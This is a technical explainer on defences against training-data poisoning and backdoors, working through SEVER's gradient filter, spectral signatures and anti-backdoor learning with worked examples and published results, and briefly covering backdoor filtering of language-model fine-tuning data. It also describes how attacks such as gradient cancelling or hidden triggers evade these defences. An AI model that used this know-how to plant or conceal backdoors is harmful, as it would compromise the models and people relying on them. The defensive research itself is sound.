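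When training ends, the average gradient is close to zero, because otherwise another step would lower the loss. If planted examples have moved the parameters away from where the genuine ones would have put them, the genuine examples' gradients no longer sum to nearly zero, and the planted examples' gradients must offset them. Since the planted examples are few, each must have a large gradient, and these gradients must point in roughly the same direction or they would cancel out. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) describes poisoning in similar terms, comparing the size and direction of planted and genuine gradients. For attacks on overall accuracy, it predicts that planted gradients will be much larger than genuine ones and point the opposite way.

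### The algorithm

SEVER starts with the whole training set as its working set S and repeats five steps:

1. Train a model on S with any standard method, giving parameters θ.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each example's loss at θ and subtract the mean gradient ḡ. The centred gradients form a matrix G with one row per example and one column per parameter.
3. Find the top right singular vector v of G.
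4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)².
5. Remove examples with high scores from S. If there are none to remove, stop and return θ.

The top right singular vector, v, is the direction along which the centred gradients vary most. It is the unit vector that maximises Σ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)², and the square root of that maximum is the top singular value. A small group of examples with large, aligned gradients makes this value large, and v then points along their shared direction. Unlike ITLM, SEVER never brings back an example it has removed.

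On the five-point data, the gradient of half the squared error is x(θx − y). With the planted point at (10, 0) and the first fit at θ = 0.46, the figures are:

| Point | Squared residual | Gradient | SEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.4 | −1.5 | 2 |
| (2, 4) | 9.5 | −6.2 | 38 |
| (3, 6) | 21.3 | −13.8 | 192 |
| (4, 8) | 37.9 | −24.6 | 606 |
| (10, 0), planted | 21.3 | 46.2 | 2,130 |

SEVER drops the planted point, and the next fit is θ = 2. Moving the planted point further out does not help the attacker. The four genuine gradients all have the same sign, so the planted gradient must be equal in magnitude to their sum. The score of any planted point (a, 0) is therefore about 3.5 times that of (4, 8). ITLM, by contrast, succeeded only when a was below 7.5.

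Adding a second planted point helps the attacker. With two copies of (10, 0), each copy's gradient has to balance only half of the genuine points' combined gradient. Each copy's score falls to 681, below the 774 of the genuine point (4, 8), so a filter that removes one example per round removes (4, 8) first. However, the two copies make up a third of the data, far more than SEVER's guarantee allows.

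With only one parameter there is only one direction, so v plays no part and the score is simply the squared gradient. Its role appears with two parameters. Suppose that 15 examples have these gradients after training:

- ten ordinary genuine examples at (−1, 0);
- two unusual genuine examples at (−1, 5) and (−1, −5);
- three planted examples at (4, 0).

The gradients sum to zero, as they should. The two unusual examples have the longest gradients, about 5.1 compared with 4 for the planted ones, so a filter based on length would remove them first. But their gradients point in nearly opposite directions, so together they hardly move the model. The squares add up to 60 along the first coordinate and 50 along the second, so v is (1, 0). Each planted example scores 16 and each genuine one scores 1.

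SEVER only narrowly succeeds in this example. If the unusual examples were at (−1, 6) and (−1, −6), the squares of the second coordinates would add up to 72 and v would become (0, 1). SEVER would then give the two unusual examples a score of 36 and the planted ones a score of zero, so its first round would remove the wrong examples. Strong variation in genuine data can therefore hide an attack.

### Random and fixed filters

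Diakonikolas and colleagues describe two versions of the last step. The version in their proof needs a bound σ on how much genuine gradients vary. If the average score is below a fixed multiple of σ², the filter removes nothing and SEVER stops. Otherwise the filter draws a threshold at random between zero and the highest score and removes every example that scores at or above it, so an example's chance of removal is its score divided by the highest score. In the five-point case, the planted point is certain to be removed, and (4, 8) has a 28% chance of removal. On average the filter removes one planted point and 0.39 genuine points.

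SEVER's experiments all use a simpler filter, which worked well in practice. In each of r rounds, it removes a fixed fraction p of the examples, taking those with the highest scores. This version doesn't need σ, but the proof doesn't cover it. The defender must also guess how much of the data is planted, and the filter removes the same number of examples even when the dataset is clean.

### What the theorem guarantees

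In the theorem, the attacker sees all n genuine examples before replacing εn of them. Let f̄(θ) be the expected loss on genuine data. The theorem requires a set of at least (1 − ε)n good examples that meets two conditions at every θ the learner might choose:

- the variance of the good examples' gradients is at most σ² in every direction;
- their average gradient is within σ√ε of the gradient of f̄.

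With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then returns parameters at which f̄ slopes downhill by at most

γ + O(σ√ε)

in any direction. Here γ is the slope left over because training is never exact, and O(·) hides a constant factor. Such parameters are called an approximate critical point.

The number of parameters, d, does not appear in this error, but it would if the filter were based on gradient length. Suppose d = 10,000 and genuine gradients have variance σ² in every direction. Their typical length is σ√d = 100σ, so a length filter must let gradients of that length through. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can give every planted example a gradient of length 100σ in one direction, which shifts the average gradient by 0.01 × 100σ = σ.

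SEVER would detect this attack because the planted gradients add a variance of about 0.01 × (100σ)² = 100σ² along their shared direction. To stay hidden, the attacker has to keep the added variance near σ², which limits each planted gradient to about 10σ and the shift to 0.1σ. In general, planted gradients of length δ add a variance of about εδ², so keeping it near σ² limits δ to about σ/√ε and the shift εδ to about σ√ε.

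### How the proof works

The rest of the proof shows that the filter reduces the variance without removing too much genuine data. With a random threshold, the expected number of examples removed from any group is proportional to the group's total score, so it is enough to show that the planted examples account for at least half of the total score whenever the average score is above 12σ².

If the mean of the genuine gradients along v lies within 2σ of the overall mean, the genuine examples have an average score of at most 2σ² + 4σ² = 6σ². This is at most half the overall average, so the planted examples account for at least half of the total. If the two means are further apart, the planted examples have shifted the overall mean. Because they are few, they must lie much further from it than the genuine examples do, on the opposite side, so their squared distances again make up the larger share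 of the total.

Each round therefore removes, on average, at least as many planted examples as genuine ones. This means that the number of planted examples still present plus the number of genuine examples already removed does not rise on average. This sum starts at no more than εn, so with probability at least 9/10 it never exceeds 10εn. In that case, SEVER has removed at most 11εn examples when it stops. The bound is loose, since with 1% planted data it allows SEVER to remove 11% of the training set. The argument also requires at least two thirds of the examples to remain, which the bound ensures only for ε up to about 3%.

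When the filter stops, the gradients vary little in every direction, so the remaining planted examples can shift the average gradient by only about σ√ε. Training has already brought the average gradient over all remaining examples close to zero, so the gradient of f̄ must also be small.

For a convex loss, which has no local minima other than the global one, a small gradient means the loss is close to the best possible. If the allowed parameters lie within a distance r of the origin, the excess loss is at most of order (σ√ε + γ) · r. If the loss also curves upwards at a rate of at least ξ in every direction, the bound becomes of order (εσ² + γ²)/ξ. Cutting the planted share from 4% to 1% halves the main term in the first bound and divides the main term in the second by four.

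Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the theorem guarantees only a critical point, which may be a poor solution. The guarantee also covers only the loss on genuine data. A network with a backdoor can have a very low loss on that data and so satisfy the theorem's conclusion.

### Tighter guarantees since SEVER

The theorem's conditions hold only if the training set is large enough. Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, found an error in the original calculation of that size. Let L be the furthest that any genuine gradient can lie from the average. Up to constants and logarithms, the corrected requirement is

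n ≥ dL²/(εσ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴

where the original had only the first term. If L = 10σ and ε = 10%, the requirement rises from about 1,000d to about 11,000d. If genuine gradients have no upper limit, as with normally distributed data, L is infinite and no dataset is large enough.

Gao and colleagues reach the same σ√ε error with only about d/ε examples, or 10d in the same case. Their algorithm estimates the gradient robustly at every training step, whereas SEVER filters only after training. The estimator gradually lowers the weight of examples that lie far out in a direction of high variance, then averages what remains. They also evaluate gradients only on a fine grid of parameter values, so their proof doesn't require assumptions about the loss of each individual example. Diakonikolas and colleagues had sketched a method that filters at every step, but set it aside as slower in practice.

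Gao and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can achieve an error smaller than order σ√ε if we know only that the genuine gradients have bounded variance. A smaller error requires stronger assumptions, such as those Awasthi and colleagues used to prove an ε · log(1/ε) bound for trimming. More recent papers extend filtering to new problems. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) obtains an error of order √ε for models that must also handle a change in the data distribution. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) runs an iterative filter inside an online optimisation loop.

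### Drug activity and spam

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER on two real datasets with linear models. The first task was to predict how strongly drug compounds act on a protein, using 3,084 training examples with 410 features each. Their attack is meant to make the model predict zero for every input. It gives all the planted examples nearly the same input, chosen so that their gradients cancel those of the genuine data when every parameter is zero. The attacker can use larger planted inputs with smaller planted outputs, or the reverse, and the researchers tuned this balance to evade the competing defences.

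Those defences included removing the examples with the highest loss, the longest gradients or the most distant inputs. Each filter ran for four rounds and removed a fraction ε/2 each time. With 10% outliers, SEVER's mean squared error on test data was 1.42, against 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 for a model trained on clean data. Most of the competing filters did worse than no filter, because they removed mainly genuine examples and so gave the planted ones more influence. The planted examples had ordinary losses and distances but stood out in SEVER's scores. SEVER's error stayed fairly low when the researchers tuned the attack against it instead.

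The paper's theory does not guarantee this success. For linear regression, the guarantee requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples, and with d = 410 features, d⁵ alone is about 12 trillion.

The second task was to detect spam among emails from the Enron corporation, with 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features. The attacks came from an algorithm by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, run with 96 settings. When 1% of the emails were planted, SEVER's worst error was 7.34%, while the other methods' worst errors ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%. Without any attack, the error was 3%.

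With 3% planted emails, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.53%. The error stayed below 7% in 42 of the 48 attacks examined, but was much higher in the other six. The classifier was a support vector machine, whose loss is zero for any example that it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, so the gradient is zero too. In the six bad cases, the first model classified some of the planted emails correctly, so they received low scores. After SEVER removed other planted emails and retrained, the new model misclassified these emails and their scores rose sharply, but SEVER had already completed its two planned rounds. A third round reduced the error to 7.4% or less in all six cases.

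The researchers added the third round after seeing the failures, and they knew how many emails were planted. A defender has neither advantage and would have to choose the number of rounds in advance.

### Per-example gradients in large networks

SEVER needs a separate gradient for every example, while ordinary training needs only the average over a batch. For a network with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training examples, G has 500 billion entries, which take up about two terabytes at four bytes each. Recomputing the gradients over several passes makes it possible to find v without storing G, but takes more time.

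Using the gradient of a single layer takes less computation. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) filters fine-tuning data for large language models this way, keeping only an eighth of the rows and columns of the last layer's gradient. This takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model with 7 billion parameters, or roughly half an hour to an hour and a half for 100,000 examples.

GradSentry also changes the score. SEVER compares examples with one another, so it can detect an attack only if the planted examples form a visible group. GradSentry instead scores each example separately, by measuring how evenly the singular values of its gradient matrix are spread. This relies on the idea that the model has to learn both the normal task and the trigger from a planted example, which makes that example's gradient more dispersed. GradSentry found all the planted examples in its main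 tests on four question-answering datasets, but on one of them, close to half of the examples it flagged were genuine.

SEVER relies on the genuine gradients having no dominant directions of their own. Diakonikolas and colleagues say this was true of their datasets, but that real data often have a few large singular values and many small ones. The top singular vector may then describe ordinary variation between examples, as it did in the two-parameter sketch with the unusual examples at 6 and −6. They suggest adapting SEVER to such data or learning features that avoid the problem.

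### Spectral signatures: the same score on features

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, apply the same score to a network's features instead of its gradients. Features are the numbers that a late layer computes from an image, and the final layer bases its decision on them. The method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the full dataset.
2. For each class, collect the features of all training images with that label and subtract their mean.
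3. Find the top singular vector of these centred features and score each image by its squared projection.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores from each class, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number planted, and retrain from scratch.

Tran and colleagues also tried existing methods from robust optimisation, among which they list SEVER, and found that these could not reliably detect backdoor images. They mention this only in passing, but the formula for the gradient suggests a reason. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the weights of the last layer is

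(p − y) ⊗ h

where h is the vector of features, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, y has a 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Once the network has learned the backdoor, it gives the attacker's label a probability near 1 on triggered training images. The factor p − y is then close to zero, and so is the gradient. The features h can still differ sharply from those of genuine images in the class, because the network uses them to recognise the trigger.

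Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups when their mean features are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where σ² limits the variance of the features in any direction and ε is the planted share of one class. The required distance grows as the planted group shrinks, from about 8σ when 10% of the class is planted to about 24σ when 1% is. For SEVER's purposes, a small group that falls short of this distance is harmless, because it can hardly change the average gradient. Missing such a group matters much more with a backdoor, which can succeed without changing that average.

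In the CIFAR-10 tests, the planted images made up 5% or 10% of one class (250 or 500 images). Without planted images, the three largest singular values of the features for images with the target label "bird" were fairly close together, at 1,194, 1,116 and 968. Adding triggered aeroplanes raised the largest to 1,613, so the trigger's direction stood out from the others.

The method removed every planted image in nine of the 16 main tests. In the hardest test, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. The method also worked when cats and dogs were merged into one "pets" class to make the genuine images more varied.

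All of those attacks used visible marks and wrong labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on planted images that had correct labels and no visible marks. Of 800 images in the target class, 100 were planted, and the method was allowed to flag 135. It found none of the planted images for most pairs of classes and almost half of them for one pair, even though the testers specified which class to search. The features of the planted and genuine images barely differed, so the attack didn't meet the separation condition. Researchers still use the score. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines it for models of computer code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) includes it in a defence for models that many participants train jointly.

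### Attacks on a network's accuracy

SEVER's reasoning applies more directly to availability attacks on neural networks, since these must move the parameters far enough to cause errors on genuine data. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) tested SEVER against their own attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). Kamath also helped design SEVER.

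TGDA treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the defender then trains on the poisoned data. The attacker uses a second neural network to generate the planted images. Each update to that network accounts for how the defender's trained parameters would change if the planted data changed. The images keep their correct labels, and those aimed at neural networks look much like ordinary ones.

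*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), by the same three researchers, introduced a stronger attack called gradient cancelling. The attacker chooses a set of bad parameters, then adjusts the planted images until their gradients at those parameters cancel the gradients of the genuine images, so that training can settle there. A variant clips the planted images to the normal range of pixel values, which makes the attack weaker but the images less conspicuous.

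The table gives the drop in clean accuracy on MNIST, in percentage points, without a defence and with SEVER. The first column gives the number of planted images as a percentage of the number of genuine ones.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA, 3% | 2.79 → 2.13 | 1.50 → 1.32 | 1.11 → 0.98 |
| Gradient cancelling, 3% | 22.79 → 12.81 | 6.10 → 3.22 | 9.55 → 5.55 |
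| Gradient cancelling, 10% | 63.83 → 59.79 | 9.77 → 7.66 | 20.10 → 16.55 |
| Gradient cancelling with clipping, 3% | 11.28 → 9.66 | 3.25 → 2.26 | 5.87 → 4.36 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that SEVER reduces TGDA's effect significantly and is potentially a good defence. It did better than the alternatives; removing the 3% of examples with the highest loss, for instance, changed the damage to both neural networks by at most 0.01 points. But SEVER undid only about 12% of TGDA's damage to the two networks and 24% of its damage to logistic regression. Against unclipped gradient cancelling, where the planted gradients are large and aligned by design, SEVER undid more than 40% of the damage when the planted share was 3%. When the share rose to 10%, it undid only 6% of the damage to logistic regression.

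In both tests, SEVER was set to remove only as many examples as the attacker had planted, so every genuine example it removed by mistake left a planted one in place. In the drug experiment, Diakonikolas and colleagues had removed about twice as many examples as they planted, over four rounds. Removing more examples might have worked better here too, though more genuine data would have been lost.

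## How does anti-backdoor learning (ABL) work?

A backdoor can survive if ITLM or SEVER misses even a few planted examples. ABL needs to find only a small part of the planted set, which it uses to train the network to remove the backdoor. The other planted images stay in the training set. Li and colleagues designed the method for a defender who controls the training but has no trusted data and doesn't know whether an attack has taken place.

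### Fast learning and a shared target class

ABL relies on two properties of backdoor attacks: networks fit triggered images unusually quickly, and all the triggered images share the same target class.

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on planted and genuine images. The planted loss fell faster in all nine cases, and in six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. It also fell faster with 10% of images planted than with 5% or 1%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the trigger being a simple cue for a single label, while genuine images include many difficult cases. An attacker could choose a trigger that is harder to learn, but would then need more planted images or accept a weaker attack.

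ABL changes the loss function to separate the losses of planted and genuine images. Without this change, discarding the images with the lowest loss after about five epochs would miss some planted images whose loss is still high, and a strong attack can succeed with 50 or 100 of them. Waiting longer doesn't help, since after about 20 epochs many genuine images have a low loss too.

### Isolating 500 images

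For the first 20 epochs, ABL replaces each example's loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ = 0.5

The factor sign(ℓ − γ) is +1 when the loss ℓ is above the threshold γ and −1 when it is below, so the gradient is sign(ℓ − γ) · ∇ℓ. This is also the gradient of |ℓ − γ|, because γ is constant and the function equals ℓ − γ above the threshold and γ − ℓ below it. With γ = 0.5, training lowers losses above 0.5 and raises losses below it. A cross-entropy loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the label a probability of about 61%.

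This is close to a method called flooding, which Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, introduced to reduce overfitting. Flooding replaces the training loss J with

|J − b| + b

where b is the chosen "flood level". The loss then hovers around b instead of falling to zero. In practice J is the average over a batch, whereas ABL's formula treats each example separately. Suppose that a batch of four images has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.3. The average is 0.6, so flooding at 0.5 lowers all four losses, while ABL's formula raises the first two and lowers the others. The difference seems to matter little in practice: when Li and colleagues used flooding for isolation, the results against four attacks were similar, with ABL's own loss slightly better against two of them.

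If training pulls every loss towards 0.5, it may seem odd that the planted images still end up with the lowest losses. Li and colleagues say that their losses fall fast enough to escape the threshold. The cross-entropy gradient, which may also be why SEVER misses learned backdoors, suggests how. A network computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities p. For an example with label y, as Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, write it out,

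∂ℓ/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂ℓ/∂z_k = p_k for every other class k

The push on the label's own score therefore has size 1 − p_y, which is 0.39 at a loss of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a loss of 0.01. If a genuine image's loss drifts just below the threshold, it gets a firm push back up. A planted image whose loss has dropped straight to 0.01 gets a push about 40 times weaker, and its loss tends to stay there.

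At the end of epoch 20, ABL ranks the training set by loss and isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, 5,000 of the 50,000 training images are planted, and ABL isolates 500. If those 500 were chosen at random, about 10% would be planted. After ordinary training (γ = 0), 26% of the isolated images were planted. With the threshold γ set to 0.5, all of them were. The same change raised the share from 21% to 100% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, and from 89% to 100% on GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 also gave 100%, though training was less stable at 1.5.

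Those figures are for BadNets, the simple patch attack. Li and colleagues also compared isolation methods on six attacks. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, which looks for separate groups among the features of each class, did well against the BadNets and Trojan attacks but poorly against the other four. ABL had the highest precision on all six.

### How 500 images can outweigh 4,500

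Once it has isolated the 500 images, ABL can switch to a different loss:

L = (average loss on the 49,500 kept images) − (average loss on the 500 isolated images)

Lowering L means lowering the loss on the kept images and raising it on the isolated ones. The kept images still include 4,500 poisoned ones, which continue to train the network to respond to the trigger.

The isolated images can outweigh the remaining planted ones largely because ABL averages the loss over the isolated and kept images separately. Each isolated image has a weight of 1/500 and each kept image a weight of 1/49,500, so one isolated image counts as much as 99 kept ones. The isolated images have a total weight of 1, while the 4,500 remaining planted images have a total weight of 4,500/49,500, or 1/11. All 5,000 share a trigger and a target class, so their gradients should affect the trigger's rule in much the same way.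 If so, the push against the rule is 11 times as strong as the push for it. The 45,000 genuine images don't carry the trigger, so they give the rule no direct support.

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, analysed the same loss in a simplified linear model. Let w be the weight that the model puts on the trigger, with a positive w favouring the attacker's label, and let λ be the strength of a penalty on large weights. Their formulas give

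w · eʷ = c/λ

For the CIFAR-10 numbers, c takes these values:

- 5,000/50,000 = 0.100 for ordinary training on everything;
- 4,500/49,500 = 0.091 for retraining without the isolated images;
- 4,500/49,500 − 1 = −0.909 for ABL's loss.

With λ = 0.01, ordinary training gives w = 1.75 and retraining gives w = 1.69, so discarding the 500 images hardly weakens the trigger. The equation has no solution for ABL's loss, and w keeps falling as long as training continues.

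Mavrothalassitis and colleagues regard such overshooting as a failure, because unlearning usually aims to match a model that never saw the chosen examples. ABL depends on overshooting, because a model that never saw the 500 isolated images would still have learned the backdoor from the other 4,500.

There is also direct evidence that a small set of triggered images is enough to represent the whole rule. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues studied CLIP, a network that matches images with text, in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025). They trained a backdoored CLIP model further on some triggered images, recorded how its parameters changed, and moved the original parameters in the opposite direction. A parameter change computed from ImageNet reduced the ASR of a patch trigger from 99.9% to 0.02% in a CLIP model trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100. On a third dataset,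 where the same trigger pointed to a different label, the ASR fell from 91.2% to 1.0%. Using more triggered images brought no clear improvement. This supports the idea that a model learns nearly the same thing from every triggered image, but unlike a network under ABL, these models were not learning from other planted images during the removal.

### Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign of the update reversed. It is commonly used in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining from scratch. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) says that gradient ascent is a key component of many unlearning methods for language models, and that adding a term for the data to be retained usually improves performance. ABL's loss also combines gradient ascent with a term for retained data.

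The method is hard to control because its push on the network, 1 − p_y, grows as it succeeds. At first the network gives the attacker's label a probability p_y close to 1, so the push is close to zero and little changes. As p_y falls, the push approaches its maximum of 1 and stays near it. If the training instead aimed for a different label, the push would fade once the network had learned that label. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Shift the Trigger* that the loss −log p_y can also rise without limit.

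Gradient ascent can also damage unrelated abilities. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this catastrophic collapse in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* Abdelraheem and colleagues found that one or two epochs of ascent could remove a backdoor from CLIP about as well as their own method, but further ascent often sharply reduced clean accuracy. When Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used ascent to make CIFAR-10 networks forget selected images, most runs either changed the model little or broke it. ABL guards against this by using a learning rate of 0.0001 for the unlearning epochs, a thousandth of its initial rate.

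Ascent can also shift probability from the target class to another wrong class. It lowers the target class's score and raises each other class's score in proportion to that class's current probability, without using the image's true label. Suppose a network gives a triggered image of a cat 90% for "aeroplane", 6% for "ship" and 3% for "cat". Ascent directly pushes the "ship" score up twice as strongly as the "cat" score, so the network may end up classifying the image as a ship. Zhao and colleagues call this trigger shifting and report it in text classifiers. With only two classes, all the probability taken from the target goes to the other class. A trigger that used to force "positive" on film reviews can then force "negative", while the ASR for the original target drops to zero.

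Li and colleagues report attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy, but not how often the defended network gives triggered images their true label. Their results therefore show that the attacker's chosen output becomes rare, but they don't show whether the trigger still disrupts the network in other ways.

### Results against ten attacks

In their experiments, Li and colleagues added a phase between isolation and unlearning. They trained for 20 epochs with the isolation loss, then normally for 60 epochs on the full dataset to recover clean accuracy, then for 20 epochs with the unlearning loss. The network has ample time to learn the backdoor during the middle phase. BackdoorBench's *defense.abl*, an implementation for comparing defences, keeps these phases separate and lets the user choose flooding for isolation.

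The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training examples poisoned. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), an earlier method by some of the same researchers, had the best average results of the three competing defences. NAD repairs a network after training and needs clean data, here 5% of the clean training set, while ABL needs none.

| Attack | Trigger | ASR with NAD | ASR with ABL | Clean accuracy with ABL |
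|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small grid | 3.6 | 3.0 | 86.1 |
| Trojan | Reversed watermark | 18.2 | 3.8 | 87.5 |
| Blend | Random pixels blended into the image | 4.6 | 16.2 | 84.1 |
| Dynamic | Pattern that varies between images | 22.5 | 18.5 | 85.3 |
| SIG | Wave pattern, labels correct | 1.9 | 0.1 | 88.3 |
| CL | Grid and noise, labels correct | 16.1 | 0.0 | 89.0 |
| FC | Optimised in feature space | 58.7 | 0.1 | 82.4 |
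| DFST | Image style | 35.2 | 5.3 | 79.8 |
| LBA | Optimised in feature space | 10.2 | 0.1 | 80.5 |
| CBA | Mixture of ordinary image features | 33.1 | 29.8 | 84.7 |

The average ASR was 97.7% without a defence, 20.4% with NAD and 7.7% with ABL. ABL reduced the average from 99.4% to 7.3% on GTSRB and from 99.6% to 6.0% on the ImageNet subset.

Blend, Dynamic and CBA account for most of the remaining attack success on CIFAR-10. ABL also did worst against Blend on the other two datasets, with an ASR of 24.6% on GTSRB and 21.4% on the ImageNet subset. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend and SIG are hard to isolate and unlearn because their triggers merge with the background and resemble patterns in genuine images. That may be right for Blend, but it doesn't fit SIG on CIFAR-10, where ABL reduced the ASR to 0.1%.

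Another of their experiments suggests that ascent itself can remove Blend. They used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct the trigger from fully trained backdoored networks, then applied ABL's unlearning to 500 images carrying the reconstructed trigger. Blend's ASR fell from 100% to 1.2%. The weak result in the table may therefore come from mistakes in the isolated set or from the planted images that remained in training.

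ABL's clean accuracy is harder to interpret, because ABL used data augmentation in its middle phase and the undefended networks were trained without it. Augmentation randomly crops, flips and partly blanks out the training images, which usually improves accuracy by itself. The undefended networks had none because it weakens triggers. Clean accuracy across the ten attacks averaged 84.8% with ABL and 83.6% without a defence, and for CL it rose from 83.4% to 89.0%, but the gain may have nothing to do with ABL. The competing defences used the same augmentation as ABL, so that comparison is fairer.

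ABL also isolates 1% of the images when the dataset is clean, and then unlearns genuine examples. This is what it cost in accuracy:

| Unpoisoned dataset | No defence | ABL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.12 | 88.41 | −0.71 |
| GTSRB | 97.87 | 96.41 | −1.46 |
| ImageNet subset | 89.93 | 88.31 | −1.62 |

If the undefended networks in this comparison also trained without augmentation, as the attacked ones did, the true loss of accuracy is probably larger. ABL adds little computing time. Isolation took just under four minutes on CIFAR-10, less than 10% of a standard training run's time.

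### Changing the settings and the poisoning rate

Li and colleagues varied the isolation rate from 1% to 20%. A higher rate reduced the ASR further but lowered clean accuracy. When 10% of the data is poisoned, a 20% isolation rate sets aside 10,000 images, at least half of which must be genuine. Rates below 5% worked reasonably well against all six attacks in this test.

The turning epoch, when ABL stops isolating data, matters less. Moving it from epoch 20 to epoch 10, 30 or 40 changed the ASR by less than four percentage points for BadNets, Trojan and Blend. Dynamic was more sensitive, with an ASR of 25.3% at epoch 10 and 18.5% at epoch 20. Clean accuracy was lowest at epoch 40 for three of the four attacks and close to its lowest for Trojan.

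A harder test keeps the isolated set at 500 images while the attacker plants more. The second column of the table gives the ratio of the isolated set's weight in the unlearning loss to the weight of the remaining planted images, assuming all 500 isolated images are planted. The other columns give the ASR with ABL.

| Poisoning rate | Weight ratio | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
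| 1% | None remain | 3.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 13.4 |
| 10% | 11 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 16.2 | 18.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 16.1 | 27.3 | 25.7 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 5.0 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 69.4 |

The ASR rises as the ratio falls, which fits the explanation based on weights. But the ratio can't fully explain the results, because the ASR of BadNets barely changes while Blend and Dynamic remain largely effective at 70%. At 50%, ABL also reduced clean accuracy by two to five points. Li and colleagues remark that nobody should train on a dataset that is 70% poisoned.

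### Unlearning compared with removal and retraining

As an alternative to ABL, Li and colleagues tried discarding the isolated images and training a new network on the rest. With BadNets poisoning 10% of the training data, they discarded 500 isolated images (1% of the data), and the new network still had an ASR of 100%. ABL reached an ASR of 3.0% with the same isolated set.

Giving the isolated images new labels did not remove the backdoor. Shuffling their labels left the ASR at 99.98%. Relabelling them with a network trained on the kept images left it at 100%, presumably because that network had learned the backdoor too.

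Retraining did much better when they isolated 20% of the data. The ASR fell to 11.2%, and clean accuracy was 86.0%, almost the same as ABL's 86.1%. Relabelling with a trained network gave an ASR of 21.3%, and shuffling the labels gave 30.2%. The ABL result still comes from 1% isolation, so the experiment doesn't compare the methods on the same isolated set. It still suggests that retraining is a reasonable choice when a defender can find nearly all the planted images, as Khaddaj and colleagues found when they removed 20% of their training set. ABL's advantage is that it can work with a tenth of the planted images.

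### What the attack has to look like

ABL assumes that the trigger is easy to learn, that the attack has one target class, and that most of the images it isolates are poisoned.

An attacker who knows about ABL might try to keep the losses of planted images high during the first 20 epochs. Li and colleagues acknowledged that this could defeat the isolation step, but they knew of no way to do it without controlling the training and left the question to future work.

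Every attack in the main ABL experiments used a single target class. An attacker could instead plant two triggers with different target classes. If the network learned one trigger much faster, the 500 images with the lowest loss might all carry that trigger, and gradient ascent on those images would do little to remove the other backdoor.

The share of planted images in the isolated set depends on the poisoning rate, which the defender doesn't know. Planting 0.5% of CIFAR-10, or 250 images, is often enough for a backdoor. At least half of the 500 isolated images are then genuine, and ABL trains the network to get them wrong. A lower isolation rate would avoid this, but would leave more planted images in training if the attacker had planted 10%. ABL also splits the data only once. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* criticises this because the effect of planted images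 that end up in the kept set is hard to undo.

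## Are planted examples learned before or after genuine ones?

ITLM discards the examples with the highest loss because Shen and Sanghavi saw a network fit planted images late. Li and colleagues saw the opposite, with networks fitting planted images early, so ABL isolates the examples with the lowest loss. Both groups planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 and trained 16-layer WideResNets.

Li and colleagues comment that the earlier result covered only simple BadNets attacks. But BadNets is also one of the nine attacks in which they saw early fitting, so the type of attack can't explain the disagreement by itself. A more obvious difference is that Shen and Sanghavi planted 250 images, or 0.5% of the training set, while Li and colleagues planted 5,000, or 10%.

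### Why networks fit label errors late and can fit triggers early

Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong at random, a setting in which Shen and Sanghavi also saw networks fit the wrong labels late. Of the images that show a frog, 60% have the label "frog", and each of the nine wrong labels appears on about 4.4%. Early in training, a network learns what frogs have in common. If it has learned only this, its best prediction for any frog is 60% "frog" and 4.4% for each other class, which gives a loss of 0.5 on a correctly labelled frog and 3.1 on a mislabelled one. The network can lower the loss on mislabelled frogs only by memorising individual images, because those images share no feature that predicts their wrong labels.

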